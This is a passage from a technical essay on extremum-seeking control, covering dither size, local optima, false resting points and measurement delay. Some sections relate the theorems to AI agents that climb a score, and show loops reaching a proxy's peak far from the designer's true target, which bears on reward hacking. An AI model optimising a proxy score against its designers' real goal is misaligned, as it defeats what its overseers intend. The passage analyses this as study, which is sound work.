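This condition rules out a second peak and any flat stretch where the controller would receive no direction. For any bounded region of starting points, however large, and any final error, however small, there are settings that bring the loop from anywhere in the region to within that error of the peak. Control theorists call this semi-global practical stability. "Semi-global" means that the designer must choose the region before tuning, since no single tuning is guaranteed to work from everywhere. "Practical" means that the loop gets close to the peak but may never settle exactly on it.

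The designer first chooses a small enough dither amplitude, a, and a small enough ratio of gain to dither frequency, δ. The designer then sets the dither frequency, ω, because its highest safe value depends on a and δ. In the version that Tan and colleagues analyse, the guaranteed speed of convergence is proportional to a²δω, so halving all three parameters cuts that speed by a factor of 16.

In practice, an engineer can use the theorem to decide in which direction to adjust each parameter, but it does not by itself provide useful settings. In an earlier conference version with the same title, Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2005) note that numerical limits can be extracted from the proof but are typically very conservative.

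In the 2006 simulations, raising the dither amplitude from 0.3 to 0.6 made the loop converge faster, but to a much larger neighbourhood of the extremum. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.75 also sped up convergence, but the loop became unstable when δ was 1.40 or higher.

Their example lies just outside their own theorem. Its plant is dx/dt = −x + u² + 4u with output y = −(x + 4)². Once the plant has settled, x = u² + 4u, and the measured signal becomes J(u) = −(u + 2)⁴. This curve has a single peak with zero curvature, but both the 2000 and 2006 theorems require the curvature there to be nonzero. The loop converged anyway. The theorems' conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

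For a single input and a plant that responds instantly, Karafyllis and Krstić (2026), in *On the Existence of Periodic Solutions with Applications to Extremum-Seeking*, prove without averaging that the estimate either approaches a steady oscillation with the dither's period or grows without bound. They also show that, with suitable settings, every starting point in a chosen interval leads to the same small oscillation near the optimum. If the signal is quadratic, that oscillation passes through the exact optimum at least once per cycle.

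### When the version with a model works

The theorems so far cover particular controllers. Engineers have since designed many others, including some that adjust their step to the curvature or to the size of recent slopes, and each seemed to need its own proof. McNamee and colleagues give a general proof. They compare a controller that estimates derivatives by probing with a hypothetical version that receives the true derivatives. If the hypothetical version converges to the optimum from every starting point, the probing version is semi-globally practically stable, provided the dither is made small enough and the frequency is then made high enough.

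The result covers any number of inputs, and it does not require positive curvature at the peak, so it applies to the settled curve in the 2006 example. It also covers dithers that have no common period. The controller may have extra internal variables, so the theory can include smoothed, continuous-time versions of Adam, AdaGrad and RMSprop, three methods for training neural networks. McNamee and colleagues do not claim that the theorem applies to the original methods, which move in discrete steps.

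They give an example in which a designer who checked only whether the averaged loop was stable at the optimum would reject a controller that works. The task is to minimize J(θ) = θ₁⁴ + (θ₁ + θ₂)⁴, which has a single minimum where both inputs are zero. They dither the second input three times as fast as the first, with one twelfth of the amplitude. The averaged loop is then unstable at the optimum, and the estimate moves away from it into a closed orbit. But the orbit's radius is 0.2427a, where a is the dither amplitude, so an amplitude of 0.1 leaves the estimate circling about 0.024 from the optimum, and a smaller amplitude brings it closer.

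The theorem treats J as an instant response, so it does not replace the earlier results for plants with their own dynamics. Its condition on the version with true derivatives also excludes signals with several peaks, since plain gradient ascent can stop at the wrong one. A controller that estimates the inverse of the curvature can appear to fit the theorem when it does not. Its state can grow without bound within a fraction of a dither cycle, even on J(θ) = 1 + θ², because its momentary curvature estimates swing between positive and negative.

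To prevent such escapes in the basic loop, McNamee and colleagues propose passing the measurement through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, before demodulating it. With one input, the estimate can then never move faster than 2k/a. The peak stays where it was, but the average slope becomes J′/cosh²(J), which is tiny wherever J is far from zero. In the running example, the climb from −1 starts about 14 times more slowly than before. From −5, where J is −30, it starts about 10²⁵ times more slowly. The theorem still guarantees convergence from there, but it would take far too long to be useful in practice.

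### What the conditions would mean for an agent

None of these theorems is about AI systems, but each condition has a counterpart for an agent that climbs a score.

| Condition on the loop | Counterpart for an agent | Where it plausibly holds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| The settled signal depends only on the input | The same behaviour always earns the same average score | Holds in training with fixed tasks and a fixed grader; fails if users or rivals adapt |
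| The plant is stable | The surroundings recover after each trial | Holds if every trial starts afresh; fails if actions have lasting effects |
| J is smooth | A small change in behaviour changes the average score slightly | Often holds, even for pass-or-fail scores, if the agent acts partly at random |
| The slope points to one peak from everywhere | Gradual improvement leads to the same best behaviour from any start | No reason to expect it in a large neural network |
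| The plant is faster than the dither, and the dither faster than learning | The score reflects the consequences of a change before the agent learns from it | Holds for a quick test; fails for consequences that appear months later |
| Outside disturbances average out against the probe | Luck and outside trends do not coincide with the agent's experiments | Holds for randomized trials; doubtful if the agent chooses when to experiment |

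Training a language model on short, separate tasks satisfies these conditions better than one might expect. Each attempt at a maths problem starts from the same state, so there is no plant that needs to settle. Hauswirth and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their survey because of its separate episodes, but those episodes remove one of the harder conditions. The smoothness condition is also mild. Tan and colleagues point out that the dither blurs a jump in the signal over a small range, so the controller can still obtain a usable slope. Random variation in an agent's behaviour has a similar effect on its average score.

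The single-peak condition plainly does not hold. A network with billions of parameters can earn a given score in many ways, and nobody has shown that gradual improvement leads from all of them to the same best behaviour. Stability is often missing too for an agent that acts in the world after training. If a shop loses a customer by setting a bad price, restoring the old price does not bring the customer back, so the score at the old price has permanently changed.

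The last condition in the table is stricter than it sounds. McNamee and colleagues construct a disturbance that is active for a shrinking share of the time but in ever longer bursts. Its long-run average is zero, yet each burst pushes the system off course for longer than the one before, whatever the dither frequency. An agent's score could behave similarly if rare outside events grew longer over time. An average over its whole history would then be misleading about its current position.

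When a condition fails, the system is no longer guaranteed to reach the peak, but it still tends to climb because demodulation still estimates the local slope. Trained systems often raise their scores a great deal without meeting the conditions for full convergence. The theorems are therefore little help in predicting where such a system will stop, and even less if the trainer ends the run after a fixed budget.

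### The theorems say nothing about the target

Every result in this section concerns J. In Krstić and Wang's theorem, J consists of the plant's settled state and the function that turns this state into a measurement. The 2006 theorem adds conditions on the slope of J, and the 2025 theorem concerns controllers that estimate its derivatives. The intended target T does not appear in the conditions or conclusions of any of these theorems.

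Changing only T in the running example shows this. The designer might want the input to be 100, so that T(θ) = −(θ − 100)², or as far from zero as possible, so that T(θ) = θ². In either case, the estimate would follow exactly the same path to 0.5, and all the theorems would still apply.

Better tuning does not close the gap either. If the peaks of J and T are a distance D apart and the loop ends within ν of J's peak, its final distance from T's peak lies between D − ν and D + ν. As the designer reduces ν, that distance approaches D. Suppose that T's peak is at 0, J's peak is at 0.5, and the loop starts at 0. The local theorem of 2000 guarantees convergence to 0.5 only if 0 is close enough to J's peak. Under the semi-global theorem of 2006, a designer can always find settings that take the loop from 0 to 0.5, away from the point the designer wants.

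## 2006 to 2024: the size of the probe and the problem of local optima

The dither amplitude a limits how closely the loop can settle on a peak. When J has several peaks, the amplitude also influences which one the loop settles on. If J is a proxy, some of its peaks may not correspond to peaks in the intended target.

### Why the probe cannot be tiny

A sinusoidal dither centred on the peak lowers the average output by ha²/4, so a designer would like the dither to be small, but noise is the reason to make it larger.

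Suppose the controller takes N readings spread evenly over whole dither cycles, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. The demodulator multiplies every error by (2/a)·sin(ωt), and the square of that multiplier averages 2/a². The error in the estimated slope therefore has a standard deviation of

σ√2/(a√N).

Halving the dither doubles this error, and the controller then needs four times as many readings to restore the original precision.

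Near the peak, the slope is h times the distance from the peak, so an error in the estimated slope shifts the estimated peak by σ√2/(ah√N). A controller that knew h and moved straight to the estimated peak would lose σ²/(a²hN) on average, in addition to the loss from probing. With h = 2, σ = 0.1 and N = 100, the losses are as follows.

| Dither a | Loss from probing | Typical error in the slope | Loss from misplacing the peak | Total loss |
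|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.080 |

The total loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, at a² = 2σ/(h√N). This minimum is σ/√N, which equals the standard error of a plain average of the same readings. The best dither is larger for a flatter peak, because the slopes around it are harder to measure and probing there causes less loss.

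The noise formula assumes that the errors are independent of the dither. Suttner and Dashkovskiy point out in *Robustness properties of a large-amplitude, high-frequency extremum seeking control scheme* (2020) that a disturbance resonating with the dither can completely destroy the loop's stability.

The shape of the dither matters less than its power. According to *Extremum Seeking Control*, the speed of convergence is proportional to the dither's power (its mean square), so a square wave is the fastest choice for a given amplitude a. Its power is a², twice that of a sine wave, but this also doubles the loss from probing, to ha²/2. With either shape, a dither of power P reduces output by hP/2 and leaves an error of σ/√(PN) in the estimated slope. The square wave is therefore mainly useful when something limits the amplitude, such as the range of a valve.

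A large dither also increases the offset at a lopsided peak. On a smooth curve the offset grows with a², so the 0.004 in the previous section's example becomes 0.06 at a = 0.4. Mimmo, Marconi and Notarstefano (2022), in *Uniform quasi-convex optimisation via Extremum Seeking*, simulated a minimum whose curvature jumps from 1 on the left to 2 on the right. The offset there is proportional to a, at about 0.15a towards the flatter side.

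### The loop climbs a smoothed curve

The shift happens because the controller does not measure the slope at a single point. For a dither of any size, the averaged slope estimate is

(2/a) × the average of sin(τ)·J(θ̂ + a·sin τ) over one cycle of τ.

Integrating by parts replaces J with its slope and gives

2 × the average of cos²(τ)·J′(θ̂ + a·sin τ).

Substituting s = sin τ then turns this into

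(2/π) · ∫ J′(θ̂ + as)·√(1 − s²) ds, with s running from −1 to 1.

The weights (2/π)·√(1 − s²) add up to 1. They are largest in the middle of the probed range and fall to zero at its ends. The estimate is thus a weighted average of all the slopes between θ̂ − a and θ̂ + a, and the loop climbs a smoothed version of J, in which each value is the same weighted average of the values around it. (A policy-gradient agent likewise climbs its score averaged over the bell curve from which it draws its actions.)

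Smoothing lowers a parabola by a constant without moving its peak. It nearly erases a bump much narrower than 2a but preserves the shape of a hill much wider than 2a. The small-dither approximation, in which the loop follows J′(θ̂), holds only if J has no features as narrow as the dither.

In 2018 a group in Stuttgart worked out this effect for a different family of extremum seekers, whose input swings further when the dither is slower. Wildhagen, Michalowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the learning dynamics in extremum seeking*, conclude that such a loop optimizes a function other than the one it measures. They simulated a parabola with its minimum at 0 and a sharp extra dip between there and the starting point, 1.8. The result depended on the dither period:

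| Dither period | Approximate swing of the input in each direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | reaches the global minimum |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | reaches the global minimum |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | reaches the global minimum |
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | stops in the dip |

Wildhagen and colleagues' approximate formula for the smoothed slope predicted all of these results except the third, where it predicted that the loop would end up in the dip. They attribute the mismatch to the formula's error, which matters most when the loop barely escapes.

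### Starting with a large dither and shrinking it

Engineers had often noticed that a larger dither could carry a loop past a local peak to the highest one. In *On Global Extremum Seeking In The Presence Of Local Extrema* (2009), Tan, Nešić and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first rigorous explanation. Their controller starts with a large dither and shrinks it exponentially. A parameter ε sets how quickly the dither shrinks relative to the speed of learning.

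A curve with two peaks shows how this works:

J(θ) = −θ⁴/4 + θ²/2 + 0.1θ

Its higher peak is at 1.05, where J is 0.35, and its lower peak is at −0.95, where J is 0.15. For any polynomial of degree four, the smoothed slope is exactly J′ + (a²/8)·J‴. Here that gives

−θ³ + (1 − 0.75a²)·θ + 0.1.

The dither weakens the middle term, the one that separates the two peaks. Once a exceeds about 0.89, the smoothed curve has a single peak.

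| Dither a | Peaks of the smoothed curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 and −0.83 |
| close to 0 | 1.05 and −0.95 |

A loop that starts at −2 with a fixed dither of 0.5 stops at −0.83, on a lower hill. If the dither starts at 1 instead, the loop moves to 0.64, then follows the resting point up to 1.05 as the dither shrinks.

Tan and colleagues prove that this works from any bounded region of starting points, to any desired accuracy, under three main conditions on J:

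- One peak is higher than all the others.
- Above some dither amplitude, the smoothed curve has only one resting point.
- As the dither shrinks to zero, that resting point moves without jumps, stays stable, and ends at the highest peak.

The initial dither must be larger than the amplitude in the second condition, and both the shrinking and the learning must be slow enough. Every fourth-degree polynomial with a single highest peak meets the conditions. Tan and colleagues found a sixth-degree counterexample after extensive plotting, but they report that most sixth-degree polynomials of this kind meet the conditions.

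A designer who does not know J cannot check any of this in advance. They advise increasing the initial dither, reducing ε and the learning speed, and finding suitable values by experiment. This is reasonable when J resembles the curves they plotted, but it does not help when the third condition fails, as it can when J has a tall, narrow peak beside a low, wide hill. The smoothed curve's only resting point may then be on the wide hill, in which case the loop stays there as the dither shrinks.

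Shrinking too quickly causes a different failure. This controller demodulates with a plain sin(ωt), without the factor 2/a, so the push on the estimate weakens along with the dither. On a parabola, the estimate covers only part of the distance to the peak before the push dies away. The fraction that remains is

exp(−h·a₀/(2ε)),

where a₀ is the initial amplitude. With h = 2 and a₀ = 1, the loop stops 14% short of the peak if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.1, it stops only 0.005% short.

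### Passing local optima with a fixed dither

The dither does not have to shrink. *Uniform non-convex optimisation via Extremum Seeking* (Mimmo, Marconi and Notarstefano, 2022) proved that the ordinary loop with a constant dither can also reach the neighbourhood of the global optimum despite local ones. The paper treats minima, but the conditions for a maximum are the mirror image. J must be smooth, have one highest point θ*, and stay within a distance A of some underlying curve that falls steadily on both sides of θ*, so that the local peaks are ripples of limited depth on a single hill.

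The dither has to be large enough for the underlying fall to outweigh the ripples. If the underlying curve falls by at least c for every unit of distance, their condition becomes

a > πA/(2c).

Ripples of depth 0.25 on a slope of 1 require a dither amplitude *a* of about 0.4. The averaged loop is guaranteed to end within a distance *a* of θ*, so deeper ripples, which require a larger dither, reduce accuracy as well as output. A designer can achieve a desired accuracy only if the ripples are shallow enough to allow a correspondingly small dither.

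Mimmo and colleagues tested the loop on a cost curve that flattens partway down to its minimum, with a ripple of 0.25·sin(10x) added. The loop got trapped with a dither of 0.5 but reached the minimum with dithers of 0.75 and 1. The smoothing formula explains the difference. Before smoothing, the ripple has slopes of up to 2.5, far steeper than the underlying curve near the flat spot. Smoothing with a dither of 0.5 reduces the ripple's steepest slope to 0.33, still slightly more than the underlying curve's weakest slope of about 0.3 when averaged over the same range. With dithers of 0.75 and 1, the ripple's steepest slope falls to 0.09 and 0.02, well below the underlying curve's weakest averaged slopes of about 0.4 and 0.5.

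The same simulations show why this result does not appear in the earlier proofs. Those proofs approximate the loop by gradient descent, which uses only the slope at the current point, and assume a dither small enough to justify the approximation. On this curve, gradient descent stops at the first local minimum it reaches, at x = 2.42, regardless of the dither used in the real loop. Even without the ripples, it stops at the flat spot, which the real loop crosses.

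This result is semi-global, and the highest safe gain is inversely proportional to the largest value of J in the chosen region of starting points. In the simulations, raising the whole curve of J from a level of 10 to 1,000 made the loop mostly oscillate, though the location of the minimum had not changed. A high-pass filter removes this dependence on the level, so the safe gain depends only on how steep J is. If that steepness has an upper limit, one setting works from every starting point, which is the fully global version of the theorem.

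Abdelgalil and Poveda (2024), in *Initialization-Free Lie-Bracket Extremum Seeking in R^n*, note that even a parabola violates the steepness condition, because it gets steeper without limit. They prove global practical stability for a different family of controllers, on a class of signals that includes parabolas. Their controllers act on signals that respond instantly, and the proof requires its own conditions on the shape of J. Their result removes the restriction on where the loop starts, which is a separate problem from local optima.

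### Letting the dither vanish

Shrinking the dither to zero would remove the loss from probing and the shift at a lopsided peak, but it would also leave the controller without information about the slope. Tan and colleagues advise keeping some dither, since without it a small disturbance could carry the estimate far from the peak.

*Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* reports that a 2016 scheme adjusted its dither amplitude according to the output, and that its designers claimed exponential convergence to the exact optimum. In 2019 Atta and Guay showed that the claim was false, because under certain conditions the loop could converge to a point that was not an optimum. A loop that stops this way has no dither left to detect that the slope is not zero.

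The 2024 design avoids this by strengthening the demodulation as it weakens the dither. If the dither is a·α(t)·sin(ωt), with α falling exponentially at rate λ, the controller multiplies the output by

(2/(a·α(t)))·sin(ωt).

The two changes cancel in the slope estimate, so the estimate still approaches the peak at rate kh. In the simplest version, the design works if

kh > λ,

and if λ is also less than half the cut-off frequency of the high-pass filter. Learning has to outpace the fading of the dither. In the running example with k = 0.05 and h = 2, the dither must take more than 10 units of time to shrink by a factor of 2.72.

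The condition is needed because the demodulated signal has an unwanted part. When the estimate is a distance e from the peak, the wanted part is about h·e, and one unwanted oscillation has an amplitude of h·e²/(a·α). The ratio of the unwanted part to the wanted part is therefore the distance divided by the current dither amplitude. If the dither fades faster than the distance shrinks, this ratio grows and the oscillation eventually hides the slope. If the condition holds and the loop starts close enough to a peak, the input converges exactly to the peak at rate λ, and the output to its maximum at rate 2λ. A further variant reaches the peak by a deadline the designer chooses, using a dither whose frequency grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

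This is a strong result for a noiseless signal and a fixed peak. With noise, the error in the estimated slope becomes σ√2/(a·α·√N), which grows without bound as α goes to zero. The 2024 paper describes this problem and presents a more robust version in which α falls to a small positive floor. It also includes a simulation of a vehicle that searches for a signal's source without knowing its own position. When the source moved, the vehicle failed to follow it with a vanishing dither but kept up with a floor of 0.02.

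### A false peak

In all the work above, the highest peak of J is by definition the right answer, and settling at any other peak is a failure. If J is a proxy for the real goal, its highest peak may be the wrong point to reach.

Take the intended target T(θ) = −θ², with its best value at 0, and suppose that the sensor misreads badly at one particular setting:

J(θ) = −θ² + a spike of height 10 and width 0.1, centred on θ = 3

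The spike covers inputs from 2.95 to 3.05, with corners rounded just enough to keep J smooth. At θ = 3 the measured signal is 1, higher than its value of 0 at the intended optimum, but the target is −9.

An exhaustive search picks the spike. *A non-gradient approach to global extremum seeking* (Nešić, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) describes a systematic version, adapted from the Shubert algorithm, which samples inputs across a bounded range instead of following a slope. The designer must supply an upper limit L on the steepness of J. Between two readings taken a distance d apart, the curve can rise at most Ld/2 above their average. The search samples where this ceiling is highest, and it can discard an interval once the ceiling falls below the best reading so far. If L is large enough to allow for the spike's steep sides, the search cannot discard the interval around 3 without sampling inside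 it, so it finds the spike and T ends near −9.

An extremum seeker with a sinusoidal dither of amplitude 1 behaves differently. The base curve contributes −2θ̂ to its slope estimate. The spike pulls the estimate upwards most strongly when the top of the dither's swing just covers it, at θ̂ = 2.05. The spike then occupies the range of s from 0.9 to 1, and its contribution is

(2/π)·10·√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.8.

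The base slope at that point is −4.1, so the total slope is still −1.3 and the estimate keeps moving down. Closer to the spike, the base slope is steeper and the spike's contribution is smaller. When the estimate is above 3, the spike is below it, so both contributions push it down. When the estimate is below 1.95, the dither never reaches the spike. If the gain is low enough for averaging to hold, the estimate therefore ends at 0 from any starting point.

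At full size, the dither lowers average output by 0.5. Shrinking it once the loop has settled removes that loss, and T approaches its maximum of 0. The loop fails as global extremum seeking because it does not meet Tan and colleagues' third condition, since the resting point of the smoothed curve leads to 0 instead of the highest peak of J. But the designer wanted a high T, and on that measure the loop did far better than the search that found J's highest peak.

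Whether the loop escapes depends on the amplitude and waveform of the probe. A loop that starts at 4 and descends gets caught if the amplitude is below about 0.7, because a smaller swing spends more of each cycle inside the spike. A square-wave dither of amplitude 1 also gets caught, even though it was faster on a smooth hill. It takes readings only at θ̂ + 1 and θ̂ − 1, and estimates the slope as half the difference between them. When the upper reading lands on the spike, the spike adds 5 to the slope estimate, more than enough to cancel a base slope of about −4. θ̂ then comes to rest near 2.05, with half of the readings on the false peak.

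### When a better search of J gives a better T

The spike shows that improving the search for the global maximum of J can make T much worse. But if R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the measurement error E = J − T, then T at the global maximum of J is within R of the best possible T. This is because J is at least as high there as at the input that maximizes T, and E can differ by at most R between the two inputs.

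For the spike, R is 10 and the loss is about 9. The guarantee is useful when errors are small. Suppose that, in the test by Mimmo and colleagues, the ripple of 0.25·sin(10x) is measurement error and the underlying curve is the designer's target. R is then 0.5, so an exhaustive search ends within 0.5 of the best underlying cost. A loop with a tiny dither stops at 2.42, where the underlying cost is about 2.5 above its minimum. In this case the measurement error creates the local optima, so searching the proxy more thoroughly also lowers the underlying cost.

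A large dither carries the loop past both the ripple and the spike because both errors are narrow. It doesn't correct a broad error like the one in the pair of parabolas, where the measured peak stays at 0.5 whatever the amplitude. Smoothing can even flatten a narrow true peak more than a broad false hill beside it, and in that case a larger dither moves the loop away from what the designer wants.

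The narrow peak can also be the true optimum, as in some chemical processes and optical devices that perform best in a very small range of settings. If the spike at θ = 3 were real, so that T equalled J, the exhaustive search would reach a T of 1, while the loop with the large dither would end with a T of 0.

The readings of J are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only J can tell them apart. An engineer who knows that the plant cannot respond so sharply to a change of 0.1 in its input would have good reason to distrust the spike and choose a large dither. Without that knowledge, one direct measurement of the target at θ = 3 would show which case holds, since T there is either 1 or −9.

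## 2012 to 2018: stable resting points that are not optima

An extremum seeker can settle far from any local optimum, even when the objective is smooth. Olle Trollberg and Elling Jacobsen, control engineers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, found this while simulating a wastewater plant. The plant's CANON process uses bacteria that remove ammonium from the water and work best in a narrow range of conditions. The process responds so slowly that a dither slow enough for the theorems of 2000 and 2006 would be of little practical use, so Trollberg and Jacobsen tried faster ones. The loop could still settle close to the optimum, but the thesis *On solution multiplicity and convergence rate in extremum seeking control* reports that from some starting points it settled far away and stayed there.

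### A response that comes a quarter-cycle late

In 2013 Trollberg and Jacobsen, in *Multiple Stationary Solutions to the Extremum Seeking Control Problem*, traced these stops to the timing of the plant's response. Suppose that the estimate stays at some value θ̄ while a small dither runs. Once the plant has adjusted to the dither, its output oscillates at the same frequency:

y ≈ J(θ̄) + a·g·sin(ωt + φ)

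Here g is the size of the response relative to the dither, and φ is its phase shift, which is negative when the response comes late. Demodulation multiplies this by (2/a)·sin(ωt). The level J(θ̄) averages to zero as before, and the rest becomes

g·cos(φ) − g·cos(2ωt + φ).

The second part also averages to zero, so the slope estimate is g·cos(φ).

With a very slow dither, the estimate is the true slope of J. If the response lags the dither by an eighth of a cycle, the estimate falls to 71% of g. At a quarter of a cycle, the cosine of the lag is zero, so the estimate is zero and the loop stops, however steep J is. If the response comes later still, the estimate has the wrong sign and the loop moves downhill.

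Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018), in *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, write the condition for a resting point as

Re{F_H(iω)·G(iω)} = 0.

- ω is the dither frequency and i is the square root of −1.
- G(iω) is a complex number that describes how the plant responds to a small oscillation around its current average input. Its size is g and its angle is φ, and both can change as the input changes.
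- F_H(iω) describes the high-pass filter in the same way.
- Re takes the real part, which is the part of the filtered response in step with the dither.

Any resting point must satisfy this condition if the dither is small, the loop's other filter removes the ripple at twice the dither frequency, and the resting oscillation has the same period as the dither. The condition does not include the slope of J.

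### Why the loop also stops near a true peak

Krstić and Wang had proved that extremum seeking can find an optimum in a plant with its own dynamics, but their proof treats the plant as already settled. If the condition is about timing, the proof therefore doesn't make clear why the method works.

At a peak of J, a small lasting change in the input has no lasting effect on the output. It usually has a passing effect, though, while the plant adjusts. The output therefore responds to how fast the input is changing, and the rate of change of a sine wave runs a quarter-cycle ahead of the wave itself. In symbols, near the peak

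G(iω) = (z + iω)·G₀(iω),

where z is proportional to the slope of J and G₀ covers the rest of the plant's response. On one side of the peak z is positive, and on the other it is negative. As the input crosses the peak, the phase swings by nearly half a cycle, so it has to pass through the quarter-cycle point on the way.

That point is close to the peak but not on it. If the rest of the plant adds a small lag τ, so that G₀(iω) ≈ c·(1 − iωτ), the real part of G is c·(z + ω²τ). If we ignore the filter, the loop rests where z = −ω²τ.

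Chioua, Srinivasan and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of Excitation Frequency in Perturbation-Based Extremum Seeking Methods*, had already proved that this error grows with the square of the dither frequency. The error remains even as the dither's amplitude approaches zero. They simulated a stirred tank in which the controller sets how fast fresh feed replaces the contents. The product concentration was highest at a rate of 24.016 per hour.

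| Dither cycles per hour | Resting point (per hour) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.019 |
| 0.5 | 23.875 |
| 1 | 23.324 |
| 2 | 20.842 |
| 3.16 | 14.585 |

At the fastest dither the concentration is about 6% lower than it could be. Nothing in the loop registers this as an error.

In some plants, a false stop occurs only with an unlucky choice of dither frequency. The peak in these plants comes from a fixed curve in series with a separate linear lag, so the response at the peak is zero at every frequency, and the phase lag is the same at every input. Much of the earlier theory covered only plants of this kind, but Trollberg and Jacobsen point out that most chemical processes are not like that.

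### Five resting points on one hill

The 2018 example is a tubular reactor. Material A flows in at one end and turns into the product B, some of which then turns into waste. If the flow is too fast, much of A leaves unconverted, and if it is too slow, too much B is lost. There is a single smooth peak between these extremes.

The tube has length 1, A turns into B at rate 1, and B turns into waste at rate 0.02. The controller sets the flow speed v, so material spends 1/v units of time inside. Trollberg and Jacobsen divided the tube into 40 cells for the simulation. They used a dither of amplitude 0.001 and frequency 0.4, a gain of 0.01, and filters with cut-offs at a tenth of the dither frequency.

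They found five resting points, three of them stable, and confirmed the pattern with software that traces the oscillations of the complete loop. The true peak is at v = 0.244, where the concentration of B is 0.920. Solving the phase condition for their model gives the following positions.

| Flow speed v | Time in the reactor | Concentration of B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.238 | 4.2 | 0.919 | yes |
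| 0.119 | 8.4 | 0.862 | no |
| 0.063 | 15.8 | 0.745 | yes |
| 0.039 | 25.5 | 0.615 | no |
| 0.032 | 31.4 | 0.547 | yes |

The dither repeats every 15.7 units of time, and at the two false stable points, material spends almost exactly one or two dither periods in the tube. Its composition when it leaves depends on the average flow speed while it was inside. The fast and slow halves of the dither cancel over a whole period, so material that stays for one period leaves with nearly the same composition whenever it entered. The output therefore hardly responds to the dither, although a lasting increase in flow would raise it a good deal.

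At v = 0.119, material stays for about half a period. An average over the last half-period lags by a quarter-period, and at that lag demodulation gives zero (the filter shifts the exact position a little). Between 0.119 and 0.063 the lag is longer, and the slope estimate has the wrong sign. A loop that starts at v = 0.10 therefore reduces the flow when it should increase it. The concentration of B falls from 0.84 to 0.745, where the loop settles.

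Nobody would observe the loop resting at 0.119, because the smallest disturbance moves it away. But this point is the boundary between two outcomes. The loop goes to the near-optimal point if it starts from any faster flow, and ends at one of the false ones if it starts from any slower flow.

The reactor in the 2013 paper runs a different reaction and performs even worse. With a dither frequency of 0.05 radians per minute, the product concentration can settle at either 0.913, close to the maximum of 0.915, or 0.033, with an unstable resting point between them at 0.226. One dither cycle takes about 126 minutes, and the reactor's main time constant, measured near the optimum, is around 5 minutes. An engineer who chose this dither based on that measurement would have followed the usual advice. But material moves through the reactor much more slowly far from the optimum.

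### How this fits with the convergence theorems

This is consistent with the theorems of 2000 and 2006. The theorem of 2000 applies only close to the peak, and it assumes that a single bound on the plant's settling time holds for every input. The reactor has no such bound, because the time material spends in it grows without limit as the flow approaches zero.

The 2006 theorem lets the designer choose a bounded region of starting points first and then tune for it. This works if the region excludes very slow flows. Halving the dither frequency to 0.2 moves the watershed from 0.119 to about 0.059, and halving it again moves it to about 0.029. At that frequency, a loop can safely start from any flow above 0.05, but it searches more slowly. The false resting points move to slower flows but do not disappear until the frequency is close to zero.

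Trollberg and Jacobsen raise a practical objection that a designer who doesn't know the plant can't know how slow the dither must be, and for a process like CANON it may have to be too slow to be useful. They also find that a loop with a fast dither can track a moving optimum well if it starts near a resting point related to the optimum. In the 2018 reactor, such a point exists up to a frequency of 0.614, where it merges with the watershed.

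The change in phase can also serve as the search signal. In *On Bifurcations of the Zero Dynamics* (2015), Trollberg and Jacobsen simulated a controller that adjusts a stirred tank's feed until the output is a quarter-cycle out of step with the dither. The controller got close to the optimum without estimating a slope. To avoid stopping at points that are not optima, they suggest slowly lowering the dither frequency once the controller has settled.

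In the 2018 reactor, that remedy could make the result worse. If the ordinary loop has settled at v = 0.063 and the frequency falls gradually from 0.4 to 0.2, the false resting point moves down to about 0.031 and the loop follows it. The concentration of B then drops from 0.745 to about 0.54. A sudden switch to 0.2 would instead leave the loop just above the new watershed, from which it would climb to the optimum.

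### Measurement delay

The simplest kind of late response is a pure delay, where the plant responds instantly but the reading arrives D units of time later, so y(t) = J(θ(t − D)). The ordinary loop's slope estimate is then J′·cos(ωD). In the running example ω is 10, so a delay of only 0.157 makes the estimate zero at every input, and a slightly longer one sends the loop downhill.

A designer who knows D can fix this by running the dither ahead of the demodulating signal, as a·sin(ω(t + D)). The two are then in step when the reading arrives. But the corrected slope still describes where the estimate was D ago:

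de/dt = −kh·e(t − D)

The controller keeps correcting an error that it may already have removed. If D is long enough, it overshoots by more each time. At the limit the error swings for ever at a constant size, as e = cos(νt). Its rate of change is −ν·sin(νt), and the right-hand side of the equation is −kh·cos(νt − νD). The two agree if νD is a quarter-cycle, π/2, and ν = kh. The averaged loop is therefore stable only if

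khD < π/2.

With k = 0.05 and h = 2, the longest tolerable delay is about 15.7 units of time. The loop starts to overshoot once the delay exceeds about 3.7 units, the point where khD = 1/e.

This limit applies to the averaged loop, and guarantees for the real loop can require a much smaller khD. *Extremum seeking in the presence of large delays via time-delay approach to averaging* (2023) covers loops without prediction. Its worked example has a curvature near 2, delays of 1 on both the input and the measurement, and a gain of 0.003. With the scaling used here, khD is about 0.012, less than a hundredth of the limit.

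The alternative to a low gain is a predictor. In the version that *Extremum Seeking Control* describes, the controller takes the late slope and corrects it for its own moves since then:

predicted slope = measured slope − h·(θ̂(t) − θ̂(t − D))

On a parabola this is exactly the slope at the current estimate. After the first D units of time, the averaged error shrinks at rate kh, as if there were no delay.

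The controller needs the delay D, the curvature h, and a record of its own moves over the last D units of time. In the basic design, D has to be constant. The controller can estimate h by multiplying the output by −(8/a²)·cos(2ωt), since that product averages to −h.

*Controle Extremal com Atrasos Incertos*, by Freitas, Moreira and Oliveira, shows that a related design tolerates small errors in the assumed delay. The tolerable error depends on the dither period, because an error of a quarter period brings back the false zero. When several firms compete, each has its own delay, so Oliveira and colleagues give each firm its own predictor. The basic design would not be enough for the tubular reactor, where the delay depends on the flow that the controller adjusts.

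### A shop that tests its prices too quickly

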